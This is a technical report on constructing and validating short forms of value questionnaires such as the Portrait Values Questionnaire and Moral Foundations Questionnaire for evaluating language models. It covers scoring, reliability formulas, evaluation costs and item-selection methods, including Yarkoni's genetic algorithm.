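# Constructing short forms of value questionnaires that keep validity for AI evaluation

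## What value questionnaires measure and what it costs to give them to language models

A value questionnaire is a list of short statements about what matters in life, or about what makes an act right or wrong. Respondents rate on a scale how well each statement fits. Psychologists wrote the best-known questionnaires for people, but since about 2022 researchers have also given them to language models to see which values a model's answers favour and whether the answers shift between versions, languages or instructions. A short form is a fixed subset of the statements with its own scoring rule. It should give nearly the same scores as the full questionnaire (the long form) for less money or time.

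This report uses three terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. An item is a statement together with its response scale. A construct is the attribute that a set of items should measure, such as benevolence. The term implies less for a model than for a person. In their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use it for systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an inner state behind them. A respondent is whatever gives one set of answers, so the same model under two personas counts as two respondents.

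### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats values as mental representations of very general goals. His theory originally had ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They are arranged in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, support the same actions, and values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and power, conflict. A later version divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

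The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these values indirectly, by describing a person in each item and asking respondents how similar that person is to them. "It is important to her to have a good time" is an item for hedonism. The usual scale runs from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". The scale runs the other way in the 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses, with 1 for the closest likeness, according to documentation from GESIS, a German social science institute. Anyone who pools data from versions with opposite scales has to reverse the scores from one of them first.

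Schwartz compares the three versions as follows. The last column is an estimate of reliability (defined in a later paragraph), averaged over the ten values.

| Version | Items | Sentences per item | Minutes for 90% of people | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ21 | 21 | 2 | 2–5 | .57 |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 2 | 4–8 | .64 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 1 | 4–8 | .77 |

The PVQ21 is an adaptation of the PVQ40 for large surveys. The PVQ-RR is a revision with 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Each item is one sentence, so the questionnaire takes people no longer than the PVQ40. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

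The score for a value is the average rating of its items. The PVQ21 has two items for each value except universalism, which has three. Researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's mean rating over all the items. Suppose one respondent has a mean rating of 5 and scores 6 for benevolence and 4 for power, while another has a mean rating of 3 and scores 4 for benevolence and 2 for power. After centring, both score +1 for benevolence and −1 for power. Their value profiles, meaning their scores on all constructs read by relative order, agree on these two values although their raw scores differ.

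Schwartz centres scores because people use rating scales differently and because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that centring removes information, because someone who rates every value high may really be more guided by values than someone who rates them all low. Neither interpretation of the mean can be assumed to apply to a model, whose high mean could reflect a trained tendency to agree. Reporting the mean next to the centred scores requires no extra data. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

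Centring also complicates shortening the PVQ. The respondent's mean depends on which items are in the questionnaire, so removing half of them changes the mean and therefore the centred score of every value, including any value that keeps all its items.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Moral foundations theory holds that human moral judgement rests on a few intuitive concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ-30; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) measures them with 30 items, six per foundation. Half the items ask how relevant a consideration is to the respondent's judgements of right and wrong, for example whether someone suffered emotionally. The other half ask for agreement with a statement, such as "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue." All items use a scale from 0 to 5, and each foundation's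 six answers sum to a score from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 12.6 on purity. Two additional unscored questions check for inattention, one of which asks whether it matters morally that someone was good at maths.

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) replaced this questionnaire with the MFQ-2, which they built on data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, making six foundations, and has 36 items. A typical care item reads "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5, and each foundation's score is the mean of its six items. The MFQ-2 drops the relevance questions because they had lowered the consistency of the scales and some researchers had been using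 them without the other half of the questionnaire.

Neither scoring key includes centring, so a respondent who favours high numbers gets high scores on every foundation. An evaluator who wants to measure relative priorities has to centre the scores separately and report doing so.

### Giving the items to a model

Putting the whole questionnaire into a single prompt is closest to how people take it. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models all 57 PVQ-RR items at once, told them to answer only with numbers, and collected 300 runs per prompt. They centred the answers in each run on that run's mean. Almost every run gave answers in a usable form. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, got far fewer usable answers when they gave the whole questionnaire to six small open models.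 The best model gave readable answers to 27 of 32 questions, or 19 when they reversed the scale, and three models gave none. The language, the size of the models and a cap on output length may all have contributed to the missing answers.

The alternative is to ask one item per call, where a call is one request to the model with nothing carried over from earlier requests. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, an early example, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 and PaLM each MFQ-30 item 50 times, each time in a fresh prompt, and took the majority answer, so that neither question order nor earlier answers could influence the result. Besides requiring more calls, this method makes random variation in one answer unrelated to random variation in the next, because the answers cannot influence each other. When Andersen and Dichas tried to simulate whole questionnaires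 from such separate answers, the covariances between items shrank towards zero.

Reading off the answer offers another choice. The evaluator can take the number that the model writes, or look at the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible numbers before it writes anything. Andersen and Dichas switched to probabilities after one model answered in Norwegian prose and another mostly repeated a single digit. They kept the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, rescaled them to sum to one, and took the weighted average

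$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k \, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the rescaled probability of the digit $k$. One call then does the work of many samples. The catch is access: Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values with a review of such methods, note that commercial services rarely expose these probabilities.

With written answers, the evaluator usually samples repeatedly, because a model draws each word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. Temperature zero should remove chance entirely, but Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests at that setting produced 80 different completions. Repetition averages out only this kind of noise, not a model's bias toward a particular digit or position, so careful evaluators also present the options in reverse order. In Andersen and Dichas's study, one model,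 Qwen3-8B, passed the attention check 99% of the time with the scale in its normal order and 30% of the time with the scale reversed. Changes of wording can also move scores, so evaluators add paraphrases of each item.

Models sometimes refuse to answer or give replies that can't be scored. Abdulhai and colleagues left out a whole GPT-3 engine because they could not parse its replies. An evaluator can instead drop only the missing answers, but then two models' scores for the same value may rest on different items, and in a short form with two items per value, one refusal removes half the evidence. The probability method hides non-answers because it rescales the probabilities of the six digits, which produces a normal-looking score even for a model that would almost certainly have declined to answer. An evaluator who uses this method should also record the total probability of the six digits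 before rescaling.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that would recur if one repeated the measurement. Cronbach's alpha, the figure in the PVQ table, estimates it from a single round of answers:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the items' sum. If the items vary independently, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances, and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the closer alpha is to one.

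Shortening a scale lowers alpha even when the dropped items are as good as the ones kept. For items with equal variances and an average correlation $r$, the formula reduces to $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. With $r = .25$, six items give an alpha of .67 and three give .50. The PVQ lost somewhat less than the formula predicts. With four items per value, its alpha of .64 implies an average correlation of about .31, which predicts an alpha of .47 for two items, but the PVQ21 reaches .57. The .64 and .57 come from different samples, so good item choice may explain only part of why the PVQ21 exceeds the prediction.

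Computing alpha requires respondents who differ. If one model answers each item in a separate call, repeating the questionnaire adds only unrelated noise, so alpha will be near zero even if the model's average answers are perfectly stable. Evaluators therefore compute alpha across many models or personas, but this can make it misleadingly high. If every respondent repeated one digit for all items, and the digit differed between respondents, alpha would be exactly 1 even though the answers had nothing to do with values.

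Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the scores, and the flat-digit case shows that scores can be reliable without being valid. Internal criteria use only the questionnaire itself, and include alpha, agreement between the short and long forms, and whether the values still fall into Schwartz's circle. A behavioural criterion compares the scores with what the respondent does in tasks or conversations, for example whether a model with a high care score gives different advice to someone in distress. Questionnaire answers often predict such behaviour poorly. An external criterion compares the scores with other instruments, known differences between groups, or human reference data, such as those from the 1,282 Norwegians with whom Andersen and Dichas compared their models. A short form can reproduce the long form almost perfectly and still fail to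 predict behaviour, because the long form may also fail to predict it.

### Counting the calls

Take a 40-item questionnaire, one item per call. Present it in two option orders, with ten paraphrases of each item and 20 samples of each version, to 25 models:

$$40 \times 2 \times 10 \times 20 \times 25 = 400{,}000 \text{ calls}$$

With 20 items the figure is 200,000. Sandy, Gosling and colleagues (2016) made a cut of this size in *Twenty Item Values Inventory (TwIVI) & Ten Item Values Inventory (TIVI)*, adapting 20 items, and a shorter set of ten, from the PVQ40.

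The number of items is only one of five factors in the total, however, and probably not the first one to reduce. Didenko and colleagues report an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one sample to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from .347 to .365. That is one fitted model, and other designs may gain more from repetition. If the gain is similarly small elsewhere, two samples could replace 20, which would reduce the total to 40,000 calls without removing any items. Putting all the items into one context reduces the total to 10,000, at the risk that earlier answers influence later ones.

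The cost of 400,000 calls depends on their length. If each call contains 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the service charges two dollars per million tokens, the whole study costs about 120 dollars, and a short form with half the items saves 60. An evaluator testing whether values drift during long conversations might place 20,000 tokens of dialogue before each item. The study would then cost roughly 16,000 dollars, less any discount for repeated text, and the short form would save about 8,000. Costs also rise when models write out their reasoning before each number, because each call uses more tokens.

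Shortening a questionnaire is also useful when the same measurement has to be repeated. Testing one model in the design above takes 16,000 calls, so a developer who tests 200 checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) needs 3.2 million. Running the original 400,000-call design in ten languages takes four million. A language without an authorised version also requires human work, because Schwartz requires at least three bilinguals and typically three rounds of translation and back-translation. Having fewer items reduces that work too.

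Making the short form reduces these savings, because someone must first give the long form to enough respondents to choose the items and test the choice. If that takes one full study of 400,000 calls, the short form breaks even after two later studies of the same size. An evaluator comparing three models once, with two samples per version, needs 4,800 calls for all 40 items and has little reason to drop any.

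## Deciding what the short form must preserve

Whether half the items are enough depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. Suppose two models rate four benevolence items and four power items on the PVQ's six-point scale, and a short form keeps the first two items for each value.

| | Ratings | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, benevolence | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Model B, benevolence | 6, 6, 3, 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
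| Model A, power | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Model B, power | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Both models rate benevolence above power on either form, so the short form is enough for an evaluator who only wants the order of values within one model. But it hides the difference between the models. On the long form, model B scores a point lower than model A on benevolence and a point higher on power, while the short form gives them identical scores because it happens to keep the items on which they agree. This could easily happen with benevolence, since developers train assistants to be kind and many models may give the top rating to any plain statement about kindness.

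A short form can also preserve the ranking of models on a value but change the ranking of values within a model. If it keeps the milder power items, every model's power score might rise by two points. The models would still rank the same on power, but power might now outrank security in profiles where it used to come last. A correlation between short and long scores across models wouldn't reveal this, because adding a constant to one set of scores doesn't change the correlation.

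A developer who compares checkpoints needs items whose ratings can still change. An item that every finished model answers the same way is useless for ranking those models, but it is worth keeping for comparing checkpoints if a faulty training run would change the answer. The developer also needs to know how much scores vary when the same checkpoint answers the form several times, which alpha doesn't measure. Widaman, Little and colleagues point out in *On Creating and Using Short Forms of Scales in Secondary Research* that consistency between items and stability over time can diverge completely; a good mood scale, for example, should have high alpha and low stability.

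### What to write down first

The intended use of the short form is therefore the first decision, followed by the population of respondents, the constructs, the length and the minimum acceptable results. "Language models" is too vague a description of the population. Items that separate small open models may not separate the largest commercial ones, and a form for models without personas may fail on models playing characters.

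The constructs a short form measures limit how short it can be. Keeping two of the PVQ-RR's three items per value leaves 38 items. Cutting it to 20 means merging the 19 values back into the original ten, so the evaluator can no longer tell the narrower values apart. *Validation of a Short Scale for Student Evaluation of Teaching Ratings* cites the rule that standard statistical models of a questionnaire's structure need at least three items per construct, so keeping only two per value also limits what anyone can check afterwards. Evaluators also have to state in the scoring rule which items they use for centring.

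Kleka and Soroko (2018), in *How to Avoid the Sins of Questionnaires Abridgement*, recommend estimating several results before starting: the short form's reliability, the variance it shares with the long form, its correlation with important outside criteria, its accuracy in sorting respondents into groups, and the savings. They also recommend checking that the long form is good enough to be worth shortening. For a form that ranks models, an evaluator might, for example, require a reliability of .80 for each value and require that models more than half a point apart on the long form keep their order on the short form. Setting such figures in advance matters because an evaluator who has seen the data can usually find a criterion that the short form passes.

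Someone who only needs to predict the long form's score can require less of a set of items, but shouldn't then claim that the items do more than predict that score. *Testing a dual-process-inspired questionnaire-primary residual framework for personality prediction* reports a subset of personality items whose scores correspond usefully to the full questionnaire's, and calls it an exploratory predictive subset. The paper argues that calling it a short form would require, among other things, a preregistered review of item content, new samples and validation against outside criteria.

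### The faults that Smith, McCarthy and Anderson describe

The best-known standards for this work come from clinical psychology. In *On the sins of short-form development*, Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000) object to the general habits of assuming that the long form's validity passes to the short form and of validating short forms less strictly than other questionnaires, though not to short forms themselves. Kleka and Soroko explain that this leniency is unreasonable because some short forms would fail evaluation as independent questionnaires but are accepted because they carry the name of a respected original.

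Some evidence for the long form also applies to the short form. *Assessing content validity*, which discusses the COSMIN standards for health questionnaires, describes a review of two short forms drawn from a bank of questions about fatigue. The reviewers reused the evidence that the bank's items were relevant and comprehensible. They rated the short forms' comprehensiveness as indeterminate, because a selection of items can miss parts of the subject that the full bank covers. It makes sense to treat value questionnaires the same way, except that evidence of how people understand an item can't establish how a model interprets it.

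The list below gives the nine specific faults as Kleka and Soroko summarise them, but splits their combined point about structure and overall scores in two. A factor is a dimension that statistical analysis infers from items whose scores rise and fall together. The PVQ should ideally have one factor for each value.

| Fault | With models as respondents |
|---|---|
| Shortening without proper validation | Applies, starting with the long form, which may have evidence only from people |
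| Not showing that every factor keeps its content | Applies unchanged; experts can check the wording before any model answers |
| Not showing that each factor is reliable | Applies, but the test needs many models or personas that differ |
| Not showing enough shared variance with the long form in separate administrations | Applies, and costs less to avoid, because a model remembers nothing between calls |
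| Not showing that the factor structure survives | Assumes a large human sample |
| Keeping only an overall score without showing that it still represents the original's sub-areas | Applies unchanged |
| Not showing validity in an independent sample | Applies, but related models are not independent |
| Not showing accurate classification | Applies where the score decides something, such as pass or fail |
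| Not showing that the savings justify the loss | Applies, counted in calls and tokens |

Smith and his co-authors also recommend six steps to consider beforehand and nine procedures for development. Ahlen, Vigerland and Ghaderi (2017) list the procedures in *Development of the Spence Children's Anxiety Scale*. Most are instructions for avoiding the faults, such as selecting items by analysing their content, giving the short form to a new sample, and examining its reliability and structure there. Ahlen and colleagues followed the procedures, using 750 children's answers to reduce 44 items to 19 and then giving only those 19 to 371 other children. Three earlier short questionnaires on childhood anxiety that they review lacked this second administration. *Psychometric evaluation of the problematic internet use questionnaire in Chinese emerging adults* (2026) acknowledges that its own short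 forms also lack separate administration and miss two other recommendations.

The entries on structure and independence suit models worst. An evaluator with 25 models and a 40-item questionnaire has fewer respondents than items, which is far too few to recover ten factors. Hundreds of personas would provide enough respondents, but the structure might then describe how one model plays characters. Independence is a problem because two models may share training data or even descend from the same base model, whereas a second sample of children consists of different children. Testing on a held-out model, one not used to choose the items, is a weaker test if a closely related model was used.

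### How much reliability shortening costs

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a short form's reliability from the long form's. Suppose each rating is the sum of the respondent's true level, with variance $T$ across respondents, and an error with variance $E$ that is independent of the errors on other items. When $k$ such ratings are added, the true parts reinforce one another and contribute a variance of $k^2T$. The errors partly cancel, and contribute only $kE$. Reliability $\rho$ is the true share of the total, so

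$$\rho=\frac{k^2T}{k^2T+kE},\qquad \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=k\,\frac{T}{E}$$

The ratio of true variance to error variance is thus proportional to the number of items. Keeping a fraction $n$ of them multiplies the ratio by $n$, and solving for the new reliability gives

$$\rho_{\text{short}}=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A scale with an alpha of .80 has four times as much true variance as error variance. Halving its length cuts that ratio to two, and reliability falls to about .67. A six-item scale with an alpha of .62 has a ratio of 1.63, so keeping only two items reduces the ratio to .54 and reliability to about .35. By the same formula, raising the six-item scale's reliability to .70 would take a total of nine items of the same quality. An evaluator who has set .70 as the minimum should find a better long form before trying to shorten this one.

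Moral questionnaires can have even lower reliability before they are shortened. In *Comparative Reliability of 108 Scales and their Short-Form Counterparts*, Sibley, Stronge and colleagues estimated the reliability of the original six-item moral foundations scales in about 2,900 New Zealanders and found values from .48 for care to .67 for purity. Two average items from each scale would have a reliability of roughly .24 to .40. Low reliability also limits validity, because a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The limit is .79 for a reliability of .62 and .59 for a reliability of .35.

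The formula assumes that items are interchangeable, meaning that all reflect the construct equally strongly and have equal error variance. Schroeders, Wilhelm and Olaru (2016), in *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction*, note that real items often violate this assumption. In data from Sibley and colleagues, the formula's prediction is too low for one scale and too high for another. Their 25-item scale of perceived social support has a reliability of .92, from which the formula predicts .58 for three items, but the three they use reach .75. Their eight-item scale of historical negation has a reliability of .90, from which the formula predicts .77 for three items, but the three they use reach only .69. They calculated the full and short reliabilities for each scale from one analysis of the full item set, so the gaps reflect which items they chose and exclude any effect of giving the short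 form alone. The prediction is best treated as an estimate for an average choice of items.

Sampling a model repeatedly can't make up for the reliability lost by dropping items if it helps as little as it did in Didenko and colleagues' analysis. The remaining error comes from how a particular model responds to a particular item, and only more items can average that out.

### Similar items and narrow constructs

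Alpha rises with the average correlation between items, so an evaluator could keep the items that correlate most strongly with each other, but items often correlate strongly because they are nearly the same question. Universalism, for example, includes tolerance, social justice and concern for nature. If a scale had six items, two on each topic, that correlated .60 within a topic and .20 between topics, its alpha would be .70. Keeping only the two nature items would raise alpha to .75, whereas keeping one nature item and one tolerance item would lower it to .33.

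Yet the nature pair correlates .71 with the six-item score, and the mixed pair correlates .82. Both figures are equally inflated because each pair is part of the total. The nature pair measures environmental concern quite consistently but captures little of the other two-thirds of universalism. A model that gives weight to protecting forests and none to correcting injustice would score high on it.

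Widaman and colleagues trace this to Loevinger's attenuation paradox of 1954, in which making items more consistent raises validity up to a point and then lowers it. They also cite a guideline that items should correlate about .15 to .35 on average for a broad construct and .30 to .50 for a narrow one. Schroeders and colleagues shortened an 89-item vocabulary test using the answers of 14,500 German pupils. Repeatedly removing the item least related to the common factor produced highly reliable short forms with poor validity, and search algorithms that balance several aims did better. Avoiding redundancy lowers alpha, which is probably why consistency fell slightly in *Development of short (CTAS-S) and very short (CTAS-VS) form* when a search left out similarly worded items from a test-anxiety scale.

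There may be a further reason to avoid near-duplicate items when testing models. A model may give two items the same rating because they share a phrase, and their agreement would then count as reliability.

The practical remedy is to divide each construct into topics in advance and set a minimum number of items for each topic. For example, the ten-item form in *Development and psychometric validation of the Amateur Football Tournament Satisfaction Scale* keeps two items from each of five areas. The Personality Project, a website on psychometrics, recommends breadth over high internal consistency, arguing that fishing nets catch more fish than spears. That advice suits predicting outside outcomes, but an evaluator who wants to say that one model values universalism more than another still needs enough items to make a broad scale reliable.

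### What very short human scales have cost

Psychologists often shorten scales. Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, cited by Schroeders and colleagues, counted 164 shortened tests in six leading journals over five years. Credé and colleagues, cited in *Validation of a Short Scale for Student Evaluation of Teaching Ratings*, warn that measurement quality suffers in scales of one to three items. Among the scales that Sibley and colleagues examined, one for a tendency to present oneself favourably falls from .76 with 20 items to .16 with one. Scales for narrow constructs lose less, with self-esteem falling from .91 with ten items to .83 with three.

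Shortening a questionnaire harms decisions about individuals more than it harms averages. Schroeders and colleagues report simulations in which scales of up to 12 items classified at best 50% of respondents correctly, even with good items placed near the cut-off.

The case for very short scales is that the alternative is often not to measure the construct at all. Sibley and colleagues work on the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, which follows more than 70,000 people on many constructs, and most of its short scales have adequate reliability. With samples that large, random error in individual scores mostly averages out. Researchers can also correct a correlation for unreliability by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, so an observed correlation of .30 between measures with reliabilities of .67 and .80 becomes .41. Widaman and colleagues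 add that scales with reliabilities around .50 occasionally correlate surprisingly well with outside variables. People also tire of long questionnaires. Ahlen and colleagues cite evidence that these have lower completion rates and get more careless answers near the end.

Little of this helps someone evaluating models. A model that answers one item per call doesn't tire. The correction for unreliability fixes a correlation across a group, but not any one model's score. Most importantly, an evaluator who ranks 25 models reports on each of them by name, which is closer to diagnosing 25 patients than to surveying 70,000 citizens. Widaman and colleagues cite conventions under which a reliability of .70 to .80 is acceptable for research on groups, but judgements about individuals require more than .90. A form with half the items reaches .90 only if the long form has a reliability of about .95,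 according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

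## Selecting the items: judgement, item statistics and computer search

Experts can choose items from their wording alone, before any model has answered them. All other methods need answers, either to rate each item separately or to compare whole sets of items. Psychologists developed these methods for people, and all the comparisons in this section used people's answers.

### Choosing by content

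To choose items by content, an evaluator defines each construct, lists its topics, asks several experts to rate how well each item fits, and keeps the best-rated items for each topic. This requires no model calls, and the choice can't accidentally favour the models being evaluated because none of them has answered any items yet. However, experts can't tell from an item's wording whether it will separate those models.

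Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, selected items using expert ratings, then item statistics, then computer search. Their questionnaire asks people, rather than models, how well an AI system reflects the user's values. Seven experts first rated 274 candidate items for relevance on a scale from 1 to 4, and the 106 items with a mean rating above 2.5 went on to the next stage.

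### Item-total correlations and factor loadings

The simplest item statistic is the correlation between an item and the sum of the other items in its scale. An evaluator calculates it for every item and keeps the items with the highest values. A factor loading is similar, but relates the item to a factor instead of a sum. Factor analysis also gives each item's loadings on the other factors (cross-loadings), which show, for example, whether an item meant to measure benevolence also reflects conformity.

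Both statistics favour items that raise alpha, so selecting on them can produce a narrow scale like the pair of nature items described earlier. They are also imprecise when few models are tested. If an item's correlation with the rest of its scale is .50 across 25 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .13 to .75, which is too wide to reliably tell good items from mediocre ones. With 800 respondents the interval would be .45 to .55.

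Models may also differ mainly in how readily they give high ratings. The items most sensitive to that tendency would then have the highest item-total correlations, whatever their content. A simple check is to calculate the correlations from both raw and centred answers and to distrust items whose correlations are high only with the raw answers.

Hegemann and colleagues had 518 people rate AI systems in six scenarios, then selected items by their factor loadings. They kept items that loaded at least .60 on one of two factors and at most .20 on the other. Of 103 items, 32 failed because they loaded too weakly and 56 because they cross-loaded, which left 15. The factors were "value understanding", whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user, and "value manifestation", whether its actions reflect that. Cross-loading is a questionable reason to drop items here, because an item that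 reflects both understanding and action may be central to what the whole questionnaire should measure.

After analysing a second sample, the researchers dropped two more items, including the only positively worded item on the manifestation factor, which loaded at just .27 in that sample. The eight remaining understanding items are all worded positively, and the five remaining manifestation items are all worded negatively, for example "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action." The factors may therefore partly separate agreement with praise from agreement with complaints. Anyone who selects value items by their loadings should check for this, particularly with models that tend to agree with whatever they read.

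Selecting items by their loadings can also make a test too easy, as happened when Schroeders and colleagues shortened a vocabulary test. They repeatedly removed the item with the lowest loading until 15 remained. On average, 92% of pupils got each remaining item right, compared with 64% for the full test. The short form could still separate weak pupils from the rest, but it did little to distinguish among the others. Its correlations with outside variables, such as reading, reasoning and school grades, differed from the full test's by up to .13. For 15 items chosen by a genetic algorithm, a search method explained below, the largest difference was .04. The equivalent mistake in a value questionnaire would be to keep items that nearly every model endorses.

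Straat, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2013), in *Comparing Optimization Algorithms for Item Selection in Mokken Scale Analysis*, identified two problems with a procedure that builds a scale one item at a time. An item can meet the requirements when it is added but fail them after other items are added, and the procedure may never find the best grouping of items. A genetic algorithm reduced both problems.

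### Item information

Item response theory describes how the probability of each answer depends on the respondent's level on the construct. For an item with two possible answers, a common model is

$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the respondent's level, usually in standard deviations from the average, and $P(\theta)$ is the probability of agreeing. At level $b$ both answers are equally likely, and $a$ describes how sharply the probability changes around that level. Item information is a measure of how precisely the answer locates a respondent at a given level:

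$$\text{info}(\theta)=a^2\,P(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P(\theta)\bigr)$$

An item gives the most information at $\theta=b$, where the answer is hardest to predict, and almost none at levels where nearly everyone answers the same way. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of a respondent's estimated level is one divided by the square root of the total. For items with six answer options, the corresponding model has five thresholds instead of a single $b$.

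Suppose a benevolence scale has three items with $a=1.5$ and $b=0$. At the average level each item gives .56 units of information, for a total of 1.69 and a standard error of about 0.8. Two standard deviations above the average, each item gives only .10, and the standard error is about 1.8. If most of the models to be compared are that high, their scores on the scale will hardly distinguish them, even though its alpha in a broader group might be acceptable. An evaluator can fix this by choosing items with $b$ near 2, which are statements of benevolence so demanding that even these models agree with them only about half the time.

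Item information shows where on the scale a form measures well, which none of the statistics above does. This suits a developer who needs precision in a particular range, such as around a pass mark. But estimating $a$ and the thresholds takes many respondents. With 25 models and six possible answers, some answers to an item may never occur, so their thresholds can't be estimated. The method also assumes that answers to different items are independent among respondents at the same level. Two items that share a phrase can violate this assumption, and the calculation then counts the same information twice. Information also rises with the square of $a$, so choosing the most informative items can narrow a scale just as choosing by loadings can.

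### Counting the possible forms

Rating items one by one ignores how they work together. The alternative is to compare whole sets. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six items for an MFQ-30 foundation, so with five foundations the number of possible 15-item forms is

$$20^5 = 3{,}200{,}000$$

Requiring at least one relevance item and one agreement item per foundation rules out two of the 20 choices for each foundation and leaves $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, possible forms.

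An evaluator shortening the MFQ-30 can check every possible form without a more sophisticated search, because a computer that evaluates 10,000 forms per second would get through all 3.2 million in just over five minutes. Often far fewer checks are enough. If the criterion treats each foundation separately, such as the correlation between its short and full scores, the best form combines the best set of three items for each foundation, so the evaluator only has to check 20 sets for each of the five foundations, or 100 in all. The evaluator needs to compare whole forms when the choice of items for one foundation affects the scores of another, as it does when the scores are centred, or when the aim is to preserve the correlations between foundations.

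A complete search quickly becomes impractical as questionnaires get longer. Keeping two of the three items for each of the PVQ-RR's 19 values gives $3^{19}$, or 1.16 billion, possible forms, and checking them all would take about 32 hours at the same speed. Schroeders and colleagues calculate that there are about $8.4\times10^{21}$ ways to choose 25 of their 89 vocabulary items. Checking all of those would take about 27 billion years.

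### Yarkoni's genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm examines only a small part of these possibilities. It repeatedly combines the better sets and discards the worse ones, loosely imitating evolution. Yarkoni (2010), in *The abbreviation of personality*, applied it to questionnaires as follows.

1. Write each possible form as a string with one digit per item, 1 for kept and 0 for dropped. The string 00110 keeps items 3 and 4 out of five.
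2. Generate 200 random strings and calculate a cost for each.
3. Keep the strings with the lowest cost, often about a fifth of them, and delete the rest.
4. Fill the gaps by breeding, which means exchanging parts of two surviving strings. If 110010 and 001011 exchange their last three digits, they produce 110011 and 001010.
5. Flip a few digits at random. This is mutation, and it can bring back items that no surviving string contains.
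6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, typically for more than 100 generations, until the cost stops falling, and take the string with the lowest cost.

The cost is

$$\text{Cost}=Ik+\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left(1-R_i^2\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of items kept, $I$ is a fixed cost per item, and $s$ is the number of scales. $R_i^2$ is the squared correlation between the short and full scores for scale $i$, so $1-R_i^2$ is the share of variance that the short form loses. With $I=.05$, an additional item is worth keeping only if it raises the sum of the $R^2$ values by more than .05. A higher $I$ produces a shorter form.

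In Study 1, Yarkoni used the answers of 114 people to reduce a 44-item personality questionnaire with five scales to ten items. The correlations between short and full scores ranged from .83 to .93, with a mean of .87. The same people had answered the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and the average correlation between the two occasions was .75 for the short scales and .83 for the full ones. Alpha fell much further, from .77 to .39 in the worst case. Yarkoni argues that low alphas naturally result from removing redundant items, and that scores that agree so closely with the original must be reliable.

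The mean of .87 is inflated, partly because the ten items also belong to the full scales. Given the alphas and lengths of those scales, an average pair of items would correlate about .78 with its full scale, so the search gained about .09 over an average choice. Part of this gain may be chance, since Yarkoni selected the items and calculated the correlations on the same 114 people. In a blog post about the paper, *some thoughtful comments on automatic measure abbreviation*, he grants that this practice could be called a fairly benign kind of cheating, since almost everyone does it, but still considers it technically wrong.

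His two larger studies avoid both problems. Yarkoni selected items using half of the respondents and tested them on the other half, and he took the items from a public pool instead of the original questionnaires. Study 2 approximated a 240-item personality questionnaire with 30 scales. With $I=.05$ the algorithm chose 56 items, whose scores had a mean correlation of .57 with the originals. With $I=.01$ it chose 103 items. The mean correlation rose only to .61, but the share of variance that the scores explained in people's reports of their everyday behaviour rose from 11.7% to 14.5%, close to the original's 15.4%. Agreement with the long form alone would therefore have understated the value of the extra 47 items.

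In Study 3, Yarkoni used 181 items chosen by an algorithm to approximate 203 scales from eight questionnaires, and compared this form with simpler methods. The best of 10,000 random sets of items was far worse. Taking the two items that correlated most strongly with each scale required 264 items and gave a mean correlation of .54, compared with .60 for the algorithm. Taking the best five items per scale required 531 items and gave .61.

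Much of this advantage probably comes from Yarkoni allowing one item to count towards several scales, so the algorithm could score each scale from five items and still need only 181 in total. Schwartz's scoring rules this out because it assigns every item to one value. Sharing items would also be risky for values. Three closely related scales in Study 3 ended up with exactly the same items, and if that happened to benevolence and universalism, a model would always get the same score on both.

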